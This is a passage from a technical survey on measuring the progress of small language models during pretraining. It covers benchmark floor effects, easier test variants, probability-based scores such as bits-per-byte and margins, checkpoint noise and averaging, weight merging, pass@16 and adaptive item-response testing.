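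Mathematics and code also respond differently to the same change. When Qin and colleagues raised the share of question-and-answer text above 30%, science scores, which include mathematics, kept rising, but code scores fell. About 80% of the questions covered science, and only some 26 billion tokens covered code. The team suspects that the model saw too little variety in its code questions. In a later phase, after more balanced training, raising the share to 70% did not reduce the model's coding ability.

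### Tests that are too hard for the model

A small model can score near zero on some tests even after training on relevant material. The 1-billion-parameter model that scored 21.0% on GSM8K-Platinum averaged 12.8% over that test and MATH, which implies a MATH score of about 5%. Its training had included 42 billion tokens of mathematics and fine-tuning on problems derived from MATH.

A larger model does not always score above the floor sooner. Qi and colleagues trained models of 1 and 4 billion parameters on different amounts of web text, then gave them all the same mathematics training and fine-tuning. After 80 billion tokens of web text, the smaller model averaged 12.1% on the two tests and the larger one 11.3%. After 160 billion, they averaged 12.8% and 22.0%. The smaller model reached only 14.1% after 320 billion. In these runs, the larger model did better only after more than 80 billion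 tokens of web text, so a trial at that point would have given a developer no reason to prefer it. Each result comes from a single run, but the 9-point gap at 160 billion tokens is much larger than the tests' sampling error.

### Easier tests and what they lose

One response is to choose a test with fewer steps or a shorter answer. Making a test easier also removes something developers wanted to measure, so they have to judge each simpler test by how much easier it is and by what it no longer measures.

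Arithmetic drills are the simplest tests. A program can generate as many as it needs, and each answer is a single number. The drills can show in detail how a skill forms. In the main run by Lee and colleagues, four successive checkpoints solved 0, 17, 89 and 174 of the 200 held-out problems, and the model solved them all after a third of its 3 billion training tokens. A model with 152 million parameters can therefore learn two-step arithmetic, so a larger model that can't do it probably lacks practice rather than capacity.

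But scores on arithmetic drills rise above the floor early only if the training text contains arithmetic, and the models trained without any never solved a problem. Drills also measure very little besides arithmetic, so a high score is no evidence that a model can read a word problem and decide which numbers to multiply. The accuracy that Lee and colleagues report holds only for numbers in the range the model was trained on. Lumbantobing and Situngkir report that their 86-million-parameter model solved more than 80% of new arithmetic problems and was competitive with far larger language models, but it had trained only on arithmetic.

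Graded word problems keep more of the original task. Mishra, Poesia and colleagues (2024) built *MathCAMPS*, a set of 4,900 problems covering 44 skills in the American school curriculum, from kindergarten to eighth grade. A program generates each problem in symbols and works out the answer, and GPT-4 turns it into a story. GPT-4 then translates the story back into symbols, and the team discards the problem if the answer has changed. In a manual check, 97.7% of the stories that passed this filter matched their original symbolic problems.

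A graded test can show progress at the lower levels while scores at the upper levels are still near zero. Gemma 2B, the weakest model in the main comparison, solved 76% of first-grade problems and 27% of eighth-grade ones. Grade level is only a rough guide to difficulty for a language model, though. On average, the models did better on sixth-grade problems (78%) than on fourth-grade (70%) or fifth-grade ones (59%). Each skill has only about 110 problems, so a score on a single skill has a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points when the model gets half of them right. Scores grouped by grade are more reliable for comparing checkpoints.

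A developer can instead use only the two easiest of MATH's five levels. They contain 1,331 of the 5,000 test problems, so a 3% score has a standard error of about half a point. This subset keeps the competition-style wording and real mathematical content. However, people assigned the levels by judging difficulty for humans within each subject, so a level 1 problem in number theory may be harder for a model than a level 2 problem in basic algebra. The model still has to write a full answer in the right format. A mixture that improves scores on the easy levels also may not improve the long solutions that make the rest of MATH difficult.

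For code, the model can fill in a missing part of a program instead of writing all of it. Ettinger and colleagues track this ability with three versions of HumanEval, in which the gap is one line, several lines or a random stretch of text, and the unit tests stay the same. For example, the prompt might show a function that adds up the even numbers in a list, but without the line that checks whether a number is even. The model has to write "if n % 2 == 0:", and the rest of the program is already correct. The model has fewer steps to get wrong, and one program can be used to make many test questions.

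Gaps from the same program are not independent evidence, though, and the code around a gap reveals much of the program's design. The prompt also puts the end of the program before the middle, and a model learns this order only if its developers rearranged some of its training documents in the same way. Two models can therefore score differently just because one was trained on more rearranged text. The test measures whether a model can complete a nearly finished program, which is useful for autocomplete in a code editor, but it is weaker evidence that the model can plan a program from a description.

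Another option is to have the model predict a program's output. In CRUXEval, which contains 800 short Python functions, the model must work out a function's output for a given input, or find an input that would produce a given output. For example, if a function reverses a string and adds an exclamation mark, its output for "abc" is "cba!". The answer is a few characters long, and checking it does not require running code that the model wrote. Qi and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models on CRUXEval, but they averaged the scores with those from tests of logic, table reading and commonsense, so the average cannot show how soon CRUXEval scores rise above the floor.

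Predicting a function's output tests whether a model can follow code, not whether it can write it. Some outputs are easy to guess, since many functions return True, False or an unchanged input. A developer can estimate how much of a score comes from guessing by giving the model the inputs without the functions and measuring how often it gets the output right.

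## Can probabilities replace right-or-wrong scoring?

A right-or-wrong score changes only when the model's answer changes, so a model can learn a lot between two checkpoints while its score stays at zero. Developers can instead record the probability the model gives to the correct answer, which changes a little at nearly every checkpoint. For small models, these probabilities usually give more stable rankings of training data than right-or-wrong scores do. Better probabilities don't guarantee that a model will solve more problems, and the evidence for that link is fairly good for code and many question-answering tests but missing for mathematics.

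### Four measures on one question

Suppose a question in the completion format asks which organ produces insulin. The table gives invented probabilities for four answers at two checkpoints, followed by the scores a developer could calculate from them.

| | After 50 billion tokens | After 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "pancreas" (correct) | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Probability of "liver" | 0.10 | 0.10 |
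| Probability of "kidneys" | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Probability of "stomach" | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Accuracy | 0 | 0 |
| Bits-per-byte (lower is better) | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Answer probability | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Probability relative to the options | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Margin over the most probable wrong answer | −1.61 | −0.22 |
| Margin over the average wrong answer | −1.00 | 0.54 |

"Liver" has the highest probability at both checkpoints, so accuracy stays at zero. All the other scores improve.

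Bits-per-byte measures how improbable the correct answer is, relative to its length:

bits-per-byte = −log₂ p(correct answer | question) / number of bytes in the answer

An ordinary English letter takes one byte, so "pancreas" and the space before it take nine. The score falls from 5.64/9 = 0.63 to 3.64/9 = 0.40. Bits-per-byte is the pretraining loss measured on the answer alone and averaged over bytes instead of tokens, so the divisor is the same for models with different tokenizers.

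Answer probability is p(correct answer | question), often with a correction for length. The probability relative to the options is this value divided by the total for all four answers, which gives 0.02/0.20 = 0.10 and then 0.08/0.25 = 0.32.

The margin compares the correct answer with the wrong ones:

margin = log p(correct answer) − log p(most probable wrong answer)

The model answers correctly exactly when this margin is above zero, so the margin shows how close the model is to a correct answer. Another version subtracts the average log-probability of the wrong answers. In the example, this version rises above zero while the model is still wrong, because "pancreas" has become more probable than two of the three wrong answers but not "liver".

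Suppose instead that all four probabilities had doubled because the model had learned that an organ name was likely to come next. Bits-per-byte would fall from 0.63 to 0.52 and answer probability would rise to 0.04, although the model had learned nothing about insulin. The relative probability and both margins would not change. Much of the disagreement about probability scoring comes from this difference between the measures.

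Mathematics and code tests usually come with a reference solution but no wrong answers, so a developer has to write wrong answers to calculate a margin. The probability of a whole solution is tiny. At 0.6 bits per byte, a 300-byte solution has a probability of about 1 in 10⁵⁴, so developers use bits-per-byte to get a manageable number. Taking logarithms also turns the product of the step probabilities into a sum, which makes progress on single steps visible. For an eight-step solution, raising the success rate per step from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the negative log-probability from 8 bits to 4.1.

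### Bits-per-byte on 30 benchmarks

In *Signal and Noise*, the Allen Institute team compared bits-per-byte with the usual score on 30 benchmarks. They used the same corpora and model sizes as for their earlier figures. The signal-to-noise ratios come from models with 1 billion parameters, and decision accuracy compares models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters.

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio, usual score | Signal-to-noise ratio, bits-per-byte | Decision accuracy, usual score (%) | Decision accuracy, bits-per-byte (%) |
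|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0 | 90.0 |
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0 | 76.7 |
| HumanEval | 6.1 | 25.1 | 74.3 | 95.7 |
| MBPP | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3 | 95.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 11.0 | 27.6 | 83.0 | 89.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 6.6 | 44.8 | 83.3 | 95.0 |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3 | 95.3 |
| WinoGrande | 4.6 | 3.6 | 49.7 | 75.0 |
| BoolQ | 1.5 | 64.8 | 47.7 | 62.3 |
| PIQA | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3 | 72.7 |

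Bits-per-byte helped most in mathematics and code. On MATH and GSM8K, the small models' usual scores ranked the corpora no better than chance, while bits-per-byte put 90.0% of the pairs in the same order at both model sizes on MATH and 76.7% on GSM8K. It also helped on some easier tests, and raised HellaSwag's decision accuracy by 21 points.

Decision accuracy rose on 25 of the 30 benchmarks and stayed the same on two. It fell on PIQA, CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and BBH (a set of hard reasoning tasks). Bits-per-byte also reduced the error of most forecasts for a larger model.

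The signal-to-noise ratio is a poor guide to these gains. BoolQ's ratio rose more than fortyfold, but its decision accuracy reached only 62.3%. WinoGrande's ratio fell, yet its decision accuracy rose by 25 points. On CommonsenseQA, the ratio rose from 5.5 to 41.9, but decision accuracy dropped from 68.7% to 65.7%. For BoolQ, a likely reason is that bits-per-byte depends heavily on how much probability the model gives to "yes" or "no" at all, which may have little to do with understanding the passage. A higher ratio after switching to bits-per-byte is therefore not proof that the new score ranks models better.

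### Does a better probability mean more solved problems?

*Signal and Noise* defines decision accuracy using the same score for small and large models. The 90.0% for MATH therefore means that the corpora that make the reference solutions more probable are largely the same at both sizes. A developer usually wants to know which corpus will produce a model that solves more problems, and the corpora could rank differently on that measure.

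In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested whether small models' probability scores predict how 1-billion-parameter models rank by ordinary accuracy, which is the order a developer cares about. They trained the models on 25 corpora that the Allen Institute team later reused, and averaged the larger models' accuracy over three training runs with different random seeds.

For code, scoring the small models by length-corrected answer probability instead of solved problems raised decision accuracy on HumanEval and MBPP from close to chance to about 80%. This is evidence that a small model's probabilities help predict which larger model will solve more programming problems. Decision accuracy reaches 95% when bits-per-byte ranks both the small and the larger models, so part of that agreement does not carry over to solving problems. No early score could reach 100%, because the larger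 models' results also vary from run to run. On the multiple-choice tests, the standard deviation between runs was as high as 2 percentage points for some corpora.

For mathematics, decision accuracy stayed near chance whichever score the team used for the small models. It rose above 80% only when they also ranked the large models by answer probability, and they don't settle whether that change of target is justified. The probability of a reference solution may have little to do with solving the problem. Alternatively, 1-billion-parameter models may solve so few mathematics problems that their accuracy ranking is mostly noise, which no early score could predict. The second explanation is probably at least part of the answer, since MATH's usual signal-to-noise ratio is below what noise alone would produce. Testing whether solution probability tracks problem-solving ability would require larger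 models, trained on many corpora, that can solve a good share of the problems. Until then, the high figures for MATH and GSM8K show that the bits-per-byte ranking is stable, but not that it is correct.

Magnusson and colleagues also compared scores on ten multiple-choice tests. On five of them, answer probability ranked the corpora better than accuracy did when the models were small. On the other five, the scores were nearly indistinguishable. As the trial models' computation came within a factor of ten of the target's, accuracy tended to overtake answer probability, whose rankings sometimes got worse. Relative probability and the margin behaved like accuracy throughout.

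The comparison of evaluation setups by Qian and colleagues supports the same conclusion, since answer probability's lead shrank in their larger models. On monotonicity, its win rate fell from 92% to 44%, while accuracy's rose from 9% to 53%. Some of answer probability's success with the small models comes from how the criteria are defined. Its chance level is zero, so a model that has learned only to write plausible answers already counts as better than random on the non-randomness criterion. But with the small models, answer probability also won 92% of comparisons on both monotonicity and ranking consistency, which do not depend on the chance level. It is a good score for small models, but developers should go back to accuracy once a model is well above chance.

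### Familiarity with the subject

Answer probability may reflect how much text on a subject a model has seen. Magnusson and colleagues suggest this explanation for a result they got by adding together the probabilities of all the answers, right and wrong. This total can't show whether a model knows which answer is correct, yet for most small models it ranked the corpora at least as well as the other scores did.

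The corpora differ a lot in how much code they contain. At least seven of the 25 include a dedicated collection of code, while most of the others are filtered web pages. If bits-per-byte on a code test only ranked those seven ahead of the other 18, it would get 7 × 18 = 126 of the 300 pairs right. Guessing would get half of the remaining 174, for a decision accuracy of 71%. The accuracy for MBPP is 95%, so the score must also distinguish corpora within the two groups, though some of that could again come from how much code their pages contain.

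Familiarity can be useful to measure. A model that has read more code usually becomes better at programming, which is probably why answer probability predicts problem-solving on code tests. Familiarity is most likely to mislead when two corpora contain similar amounts of a subject but one explains it better or has fewer mistakes. For example, a developer comparing two ways of filtering the same mathematical web pages needs a score that depends on getting the mathematics right.

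### Finished models

Comparisons of finished models are more encouraging, though they do not measure the probability of benchmark answers. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured the bits per character that 31 publicly available models needed to encode raw text. A model that predicts text better needs fewer bits. The paper used web pages for knowledge and commonsense, Python-heavy GitHub code for programming, and mathematics papers for mathematical reasoning. In each area, the correlation between bits per character and average benchmark score was about −0.95, where −1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

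All but one of these models had at least 6 billion parameters, and the largest had 72 billion. The team left out poorly trained models because their benchmark scores are too noisy. A correlation across such a wide range of sizes can be very strong because larger models are better at both predicting text and solving problems. Such a correlation does not show that a small difference in bits per character can distinguish two 1-billion-parameter models of the same design.

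A later study found that the relationship for code is less simple. In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) repeated the earlier code comparison with newer code models and found no clear correlation. They then collected new text from GitHub repositories created between May and November 2024, after the models' training data ended, and added benchmarks covering several programming languages and tasks such as repairing and explaining code.

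The team also gave each model a short extra round of training to reduce answers that the checking program could not read. They used 4,995 examples reformatted to match the benchmarks, and stopped once at most about 1% of the model's answers were empty. On an extended version of MBPP, StarCoder2-3B's empty answers fell from 136 to 1. The team chose examples that the models should already have seen in pretraining, so that the extra training would teach format and not programming, although it is hard to be sure it taught nothing else. So when probabilities disagree with the number of solved problems, the number of solved problems can be the inaccurate measure.

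After these changes, bits per character had a correlation of −0.956 with the logarithm of the benchmark score. The team chose the logarithm after comparing the fit with and without it, so the shape of the curve is a little less certain than the correlation suggests. If the logarithmic relationship holds, each equal fall in bits per character multiplies the score by the same factor. If, hypothetically, a fall of 0.05 multiplied the score by 1.3, a model at 40% would rise to 52%, while one at 3% would rise only to 3.9%, a gain of one or two of HumanEval's 164 problems. This would explain how an early model can steadily improve at prediction while solving almost no additional problems, but it extends a curve fitted to finished models into a range the team did not test.

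### Comparing right answers with wrong ones

In the E2LM competition, a probability score did worse than accuracy. Team Shaikespear took the log-probability of the correct answer given the question and divided it by the answer's length, which is very close to bits-per-byte with the sign reversed. TII gives the results on MMLU-Pro:

| Score used | Signal quality | Ranking consistency | Scientific compliance | Total |
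|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Likelihood of the correct answer | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

Ranking consistency, the part of the competition score closest to decision accuracy, is practically the same in both rows, so this result need not contradict *Signal and Noise*, where bits-per-byte improved MMLU-Pro's decision accuracy from 83.0% to 89.0%. Of the 0.12 difference in the total, about 0.07 comes from compliance and 0.05 from signal quality. The compliance part is hard to interpret because log-probabilities and accuracies are in different units and the published formula does not put them on a common scale. Signal quality does not depend on units, so its drop from 0.93 to 0.82 is more reliable.

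The missing comparison with wrong answers could explain that drop, though no team tested this. A small change in the weights can make shorter answers, or answers that begin with "the", more probable, and this moves the probability of right and wrong answers together. Shaikespear's score rises or falls with every such change, while accuracy and margins largely cancel it out. The same effect could lower compliance. If most of an answer's probability depends on ordinary wording, which a web-only model also learns, the benefit of science-rich text will be small next to the gain both models share. The team found that questions of different lengths produced clearly separate curves, and concluded that likelihood alone can be confounded by the surface form of the text.

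There is also evidence against this explanation. Science-rich training should make all academic-sounding answers more probable, right or wrong, and this should raise the compliance of a likelihood score. Answer probability also ignores the wrong answers, yet it gave smooth curves in Qian and colleagues' experiments.

The way of averaging may matter too. Qian's team averaged probabilities, whereas Shaikespear averaged their logarithms. Suppose a model's probability for the correct answer rises from 0.3 to 0.4 on one question and falls from 0.0001 to 0.00001 on another. The average probability rises from 0.15 to 0.20, but the average log-probability falls from −5.2 to −6.2. A few correct answers with probabilities near zero can therefore dominate a log-based score.

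Two other winning teams compared right answers with wrong ones, using MMLU questions in the completion format. Morai used the right answer's margin over the average wrong answer, on a log scale. The team reasoned that if two models both give the right answer a probability of 0.6, the one that gives less to plausible-sounding wrong answers knows the subject better. The team also tried removing the logarithm and replacing the average with the most or least probable wrong answer, and found that the average gave the most stable curve. Noor used the margin over the most probable wrong answer.

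These results are less favourable to margins than the teams' success suggests. Morai's margin alone scored 0.72, about the same as plain accuracy on MMLU-var. The total rose to 0.801 only after the team also filtered the questions. Noor reported much smoother curves for the margin than for accuracy, but it had already discarded questions on which its confidence-based score did not rise during training, so a rising curve was partly guaranteed. The published totals do not support TII's conclusion that confidence-based measures consistently beat accuracy at detecting gradual progress, and Shaikespear's result goes against it if likelihood counts as a measure of confidence.

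What margins measure is a stronger reason to use them than those scores are. A margin improves only if the correct answer becomes more probable relative to the wrong ones, so it is much harder to raise through fluency alone. Answer probability has worked better for ranking corpora with very small models. A developer can use all these scores, because they are computed from the same stored probabilities. If bits-per-byte improves while the margin stays flat, as in the example where all four probabilities doubled, the model is probably becoming more familiar with the wording and not with the facts.

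### One reference solution among many

Mathematics problems and programming tasks have many correct solutions, but bits-per-byte measures the probability of only one. Suppose the task is to write a function that adds up the even numbers in a list, and the reference solution is a 100-byte loop. The figures below are invented and compare two models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of writing the reference solution | 0.001 | 0.01 |
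| Probability of writing some other correct program | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Chance of solving the task | 30% | 6% |
| Bits-per-byte of the reference solution | 0.100 | 0.066 |

Model A solves the task five times as often as model B, but bits-per-byte ranks model B first. Averaging over many problems removes some of this error, but not all of it if one model's training text consistently differs in style from the reference solutions. A model trained on code that favours one-line expressions will look worse on a benchmark whose solutions use loops. Conversely, training on text in the style of GSM8K's solutions could improve a model's bits-per-byte on GSM8K before its arithmetic improves.

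A related problem is that the training data may contain copies of the solutions, since HumanEval and MBPP date from 2021. A model that has seen a solution will give it a high probability even if it couldn't write the program unaided. Huang and colleagues reduced this risk for their raw text by using the newest text available. For the benchmarks, they checked the 20% of tokens in each example to which the model gave the lowest probability. If even those tokens are fairly probable, the model has probably seen the example. The same check would work on reference solutions.

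A developer can also write a few different correct solutions to each problem and use the most probable one, which reduces the penalty for differences in style. Another option is to add an incorrect version of each solution, for example one that tests for odd numbers instead of even ones, and measure how much more probable the correct version is. The two versions would have almost identical wording and layout, so a higher probability for the correct one would have to come mostly from the detail that makes it right. Developers would still need to test whether small models' scores predict how many problems larger models solve, as Magnusson and colleagues did for answer probability.

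## How can the noise between checkpoints be reduced?

Two checkpoints saved a few hours apart in the same run can get noticeably different scores, although the model has barely changed. Scoring probabilities instead of counting right answers removes some of this noise. The remaining noise has several sources, and each remedy reduces the noise from only some of them.

### Where the noise comes from

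| Source | What varies | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Initialisation | The random starting weights | Repeating the run |
| Data order | The order in which the model reads its training text | Repeating the run |
| Drift between steps | The weights at neighbouring checkpoints of one run | Averaging over checkpoints |
| Answer sampling | The tokens a model happens to draw when it writes an answer | Several answers per question |
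| Finite test set | Which questions happen to be in the test | More questions |

Unlike the other sources of noise, an unusually hard selection of test questions lowers the whole training curve without making it jagged, because every checkpoint answers the same questions. A small test still produces jagged curves, because each answer that changes between right and wrong moves the score further.

Published error margins usually cover only the noise from having a limited number of test questions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports fine-tuning a model several times, changing only the random seed, which set the data order and the starting values of some added weights. The usual margin for its 1,000-question test was ±3.4 points, and the variation between training runs was about twice as large. If both figures are the same kind of margin and the two sources of noise are independent,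 the combined margin is √(3.4² + 6.8²), or about 7.6 points, and adding more questions could not lower it below about 6.8.

Random sampling of answers can change a checkpoint's score as much as training does. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) generated answers from the same fixed checkpoints with three random seeds. Although each score already averaged 32 answers per problem, the standard deviation across seeds was 0.7 to 1.2 points on a 30-problem competition test and 0.2 to 0.8 on an 83-problem one. Three seeds give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, but a one-point gap on the smaller test means little.

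Both of those results come from fine-tuning. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy among eight pretraining runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. The differences remained substantial when the data order was the same and only the starting weights changed. Accuracy on HellaSwag was relatively stable.

Few developers can afford to repeat pretraining runs. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether training a model on artificial sequences first helps it. Its 3-billion-parameter experiments used about 1.07 trillion tokens, so only the most important configuration was repeated with different seeds. One measured benefit, better word-for-word recall of text, appeared with two of the three seeds and reversed with the third. Its average size was comparable to the variation between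 checkpoints.

*Signal and Noise* describes a way to find noisy benchmarks without repeating training runs. In its 20 repeated runs, a benchmark's variation over the last checkpoints of one run correlated strongly with its variation between runs (R² of 0.82 or more) and even more strongly with its variation from checkpoint to checkpoint over the whole run (R² of 0.95).

These figures compare benchmarks with one another, so they do not show that the different kinds of noise are equally large. R² could be high even if variation between runs were twice the variation between checkpoints on every benchmark. The team also averaged each run's last 20 checkpoints before comparing runs, so the variation it measured between runs is what remains after averaging.

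A noise estimate also needs enough checkpoints. The Allen Institute team took 30 late checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model and tested how often a smaller selection gave a standard deviation within 20% of the full set's. For ARC-Challenge, five checkpoints did so 44% of the time and 20 did so 98% of the time. The 98% figure is too optimistic, because 20 checkpoints drawn from 30 are bound to resemble the whole set. With 20 independent checkpoints and normally distributed scores, the estimate would fall within 20% of the true standard deviation about 78% of the time. Five checkpoints can show that a test is very noisy, but they can't reliably show which of two similarly noisy tests is noisier.

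### Averaging the scores of neighbouring checkpoints

The simplest way to reduce the noise is to report the mean score of the last few checkpoints instead of the final checkpoint's score. If the noise is independent between checkpoints, averaging five scores divides its standard deviation by √5, or about 2.2. This requires no extra testing if the developer already tests every checkpoint.

The Allen Institute team measured the benefit by using 60-million-parameter models to predict the ranking of 1-billion-parameter models trained on the same 25 corpora. They scored the models by bits-per-byte averaged over 30 benchmarks.

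| Which models' scores the team averaged | Decision accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Neither (final checkpoint only) | 68.9 |
| The large models | 69.5 |
| The small models | 70.7 |
| Both | 71.3 |

The gain of 2.4 points is about seven of the 300 pairs of corpora. Individual benchmarks gained less. HellaSwag rose from 92.4% to 94.0%, the mathematics and code benchmarks shown did not change, and five benchmarks, including PIQA and MMLU-Pro, fell by up to 0.9 points. The choice of benchmark mattered far more. MMLU alone, with no averaging, ranked 91.5% of pairs correctly, 20 points more than the smoothed average of all 30 benchmarks.

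Averaging also helps when a developer compares two unfinished runs. For this, the team used an exponential moving average, which mixes each new score with the previous average so that older checkpoints gradually lose influence. On HellaSwag, ARC-Challenge and MMLU, the smoothed scores predicted the models' final ranking better than single checkpoints did at almost every point in training.

Averaging the scores of recent checkpoints reduces noise, but the average lags behind a rising score. Suppose a model gains 1 point per checkpoint and the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points. The mean of the last five scores has a standard deviation of only 0.9 points, but it is 2 points below the model's current level. When two models are compared, the lag cancels out if they improve at the same rate. If one is improving faster, the average understates its lead. Fitting a straight line to the five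 scores and using its value at the latest checkpoint removes the lag, but lowers the noise only to about 1.5 points.

### Merging weights and repeating the answers

A developer can also average the models themselves. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *MaP*, combined this with repeated sampling of answers. At each test point they took the last N checkpoints and averaged every weight across them:

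merged weights = (1/N) × (weights at checkpoint T + weights at T − 1 + … + weights at T − N + 1)

They used the merged model only for testing, and training continued from the latest ordinary checkpoint. If the random part of each checkpoint's weights is independent, merging divides its variance by N. If the random parts have an average correlation of ρ, the remaining share of the variance is

(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

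Averaging scores over five checkpoints reduces the noise variance to 20% of a single checkpoint's if the correlation ρ between their noise is 0, and to 60% if ρ is 0.5. Wang and colleagues argue that ρ was close to zero because their checkpoints were billions of tokens apart, but they do not report measuring it.

For mathematics and code, they also had the merged model write 16 answers to each problem and reported pass@16, the probability that at least one of 16 answers is right. They measured stability with Kendall's τ between the order of the checkpoints and their scores. τ is 1 when every later checkpoint scores higher and about 0 when there is no trend. The table shows the average over GSM8K, MATH, HumanEval and MBPP during a run of 1 trillion tokens.

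| Model | One checkpoint, one answer | Five merged checkpoints | 16 answers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 4 billion, partly active | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| 8 billion, partly active | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.81 |

The two larger models use only some of their parameters for each token, about 1.4 billion in the largest. The paper reports 0.562 for the smallest model with 16 answers, but the four benchmark values behind that figure average 0.71.

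Using both remedies gave every model its best average, but not its best result on every benchmark. On MATH, the 4-billion-parameter model had a τ of 0.81 with repeated answers alone and 0.62 with both. The results for single benchmarks are also uncertain. For the smallest model on HumanEval, τ rose from 0.13 to 0.49, but the 95% confidence intervals, −0.31 to 0.57 and 0.00 to 0.89, overlap heavily.

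Merging checkpoints partly guarantees a higher τ, because neighbouring merged models share four of their five checkpoints. Their scores will be similar whether or not merging gives a better measure of ability.

The evidence on model rankings is more useful. Wang and colleagues pretrained 12 models of 243 million parameters on 152 billion tokens, varying only the learning-rate schedule in the last tenth of the run, and then fine-tuned them all in the same way. Ranking the pretrained models on a single answer per problem predicted their order after fine-tuning no better than chance, since fine-tuning reversed 50% of the pairs. With pass@16, it reversed 15 of the 66 pairs (22.73%). The improvement is large, but it comes from one small experiment that tested repeated answers without merging.

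When there are exactly 16 answers, pass@16 is 1 if any of them is right and 0 otherwise. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, this score has about 13 times the variance of marking a single answer. Pass@16 still helps because the score also moves much further when the model improves. On a single problem, it distinguishes two models no better, to a first approximation, than the share of right answers among the same 16. Across a whole test, it gives more weight to problems that the model rarely solves, where early progress tends to appear.

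Wang and colleagues' comparison of scores based on the same 16 answers fits this explanation. On GSM8K, τ was 0.55 for a single most-probable answer, 0.50 for pass@1 and 0.72 for pass@16. On multiple-choice tests, where guessing soon finds the right letter, repeated attempts lowered τ. On CMMLU, a Chinese test of academic knowledge, it fell from 0.91 with one answer to 0.30 with pass@4.

By the team's formula, 16 answers take about 11.5 times as much compute as one. Merging takes much less, since it needs only stored checkpoints and a single test of the merged model, but it is harder to use early in training. Wang and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 12.5 billion tokens and found that merging four to eight worked well. Eight such checkpoints span 87.5 billion tokens, almost half of the first 200 billion. Saving more often would shorten the span, but neighbouring checkpoints would then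 be more alike, so merging them would remove less noise.

A merged model also differs from the model the developer is training. In Wang and colleagues' example, it scored higher than the mean of its five checkpoints and sometimes higher than the best of them. They see this as an advantage, because merging has a similar effect to lowering the learning rate, which developers normally do at the end of a run. A merged model could therefore be a better guide to the finished model than any raw checkpoint, but its scores are not comparable with another team's single-checkpoint scores.

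Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, studied both merging checkpoints and taking a majority vote among them. In the vote, each of the last 2 to 20 checkpoints answers the question, and the most common answer is scored. Voting avoids any damage from averaging weights, and a developer who has stored the answers can do it without running a model again. It needs a fixed set of possible answers, so it suits multiple-choice tests better than programming tests.

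### Choosing questions that suit the model's level

Early in training, a model gets nearly all the questions on a hard test wrong, so most of them provide little information about its ability. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) addressed this by giving different checkpoints different questions, as some computerised school exams do with students.

Their method relies on item response theory, a branch of educational testing that estimates a test-taker's ability and the properties of each question on one scale. In the two-parameter version, the probability of a right answer is

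p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination. When ability equals difficulty, p is 50%. A question with a high a separates models just below its difficulty from models just above it, while a question with a low a is answered about equally often by weak and strong models, perhaps because its answer key is wrong.

How much a question reveals about a model of ability θ is its Fisher information:

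I = a² × p × (1 − p)

In the two-parameter logistic model, a question's information about a checkpoint's ability θ is a²p(1 − p), where a is the question's discrimination and p is the checkpoint's probability of answering correctly. Information is largest when p is 50%, which happens when the question's difficulty b equals θ. For an early checkpoint with θ = −2, an easy question with a = 1.5 and b = −2 has an information of 2.25 × 0.25 = 0.56. A hard question with the same a and b = 2 has p = 0.0025 and an information of about 0.0055, so the developer would need about 100 such questions to learn as much as from the easy one.

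Hofmann and colleagues estimated a and b for every question from the published results of 102 pretrained models, separately for each benchmark. To test a checkpoint, the program gives it a first question, estimates θ from the answer, picks the remaining question that is most informative at that θ, and repeats until it reaches a set number of questions. The next question is usually harder after a right answer and easier after a wrong one. The checkpoint's score is the final estimate of θ.

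They tried this on six public pretraining runs of models with 2.8 to 65 billion parameters, using 61 to 94 checkpoints from each. The benchmarks were ARC-Challenge, GSM8K, HellaSwag, MMLU, TruthfulQA and WinoGrande. They measured monotonicity as the absolute value of the Spearman correlation used in the E2LM competition, and total variation as the sum of all the ups and downs divided by the net change over the run.

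| Score | Questions per benchmark | Total variation (lower is better) | Monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on random questions | 50 | 19.1 | 0.62 |
| Ability from random questions | 50 | 15.7 | 0.69 |
| Ability from adaptive questions | 50 | 6.5 | 0.86 |
| Accuracy on random questions | 500 | 10.2 | 0.79 |
| Ability from random questions | 500 | 10.9 | 0.85 |
| Ability from adaptive questions | 500 | 4.9 | 0.88 |
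| Accuracy on the full benchmark | All | 23.8 | 0.85 |

Estimating ability from random questions did little to reduce the noise, so most of the reduction came from choosing questions adaptively. Fifty adaptive questions gave curves about as monotonic as the full benchmarks. Adaptive selection also picked fewer questions with wrong answer keys, averaging 0.01 per 100 MMLU questions, compared with 0.75 per 100 chosen at random.

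The total variation figures exaggerate the gain over full benchmarks. Accuracy on every question cannot really be noisier than accuracy on 500 random ones, yet its total variation is more than twice as high. This is probably because the measure divides by the net change, so a run that ends close to where it started gets an enormous value and dominates the average. Monotonicity does not have this problem, and its gain over the full benchmark is only 0.03. The main benefit is that a developer can get a similar curve from far fewer questions. When testing stopped once the estimate was precise enough, one run needed about 20 HellaSwag questions at the start of training and more than 80 midway.

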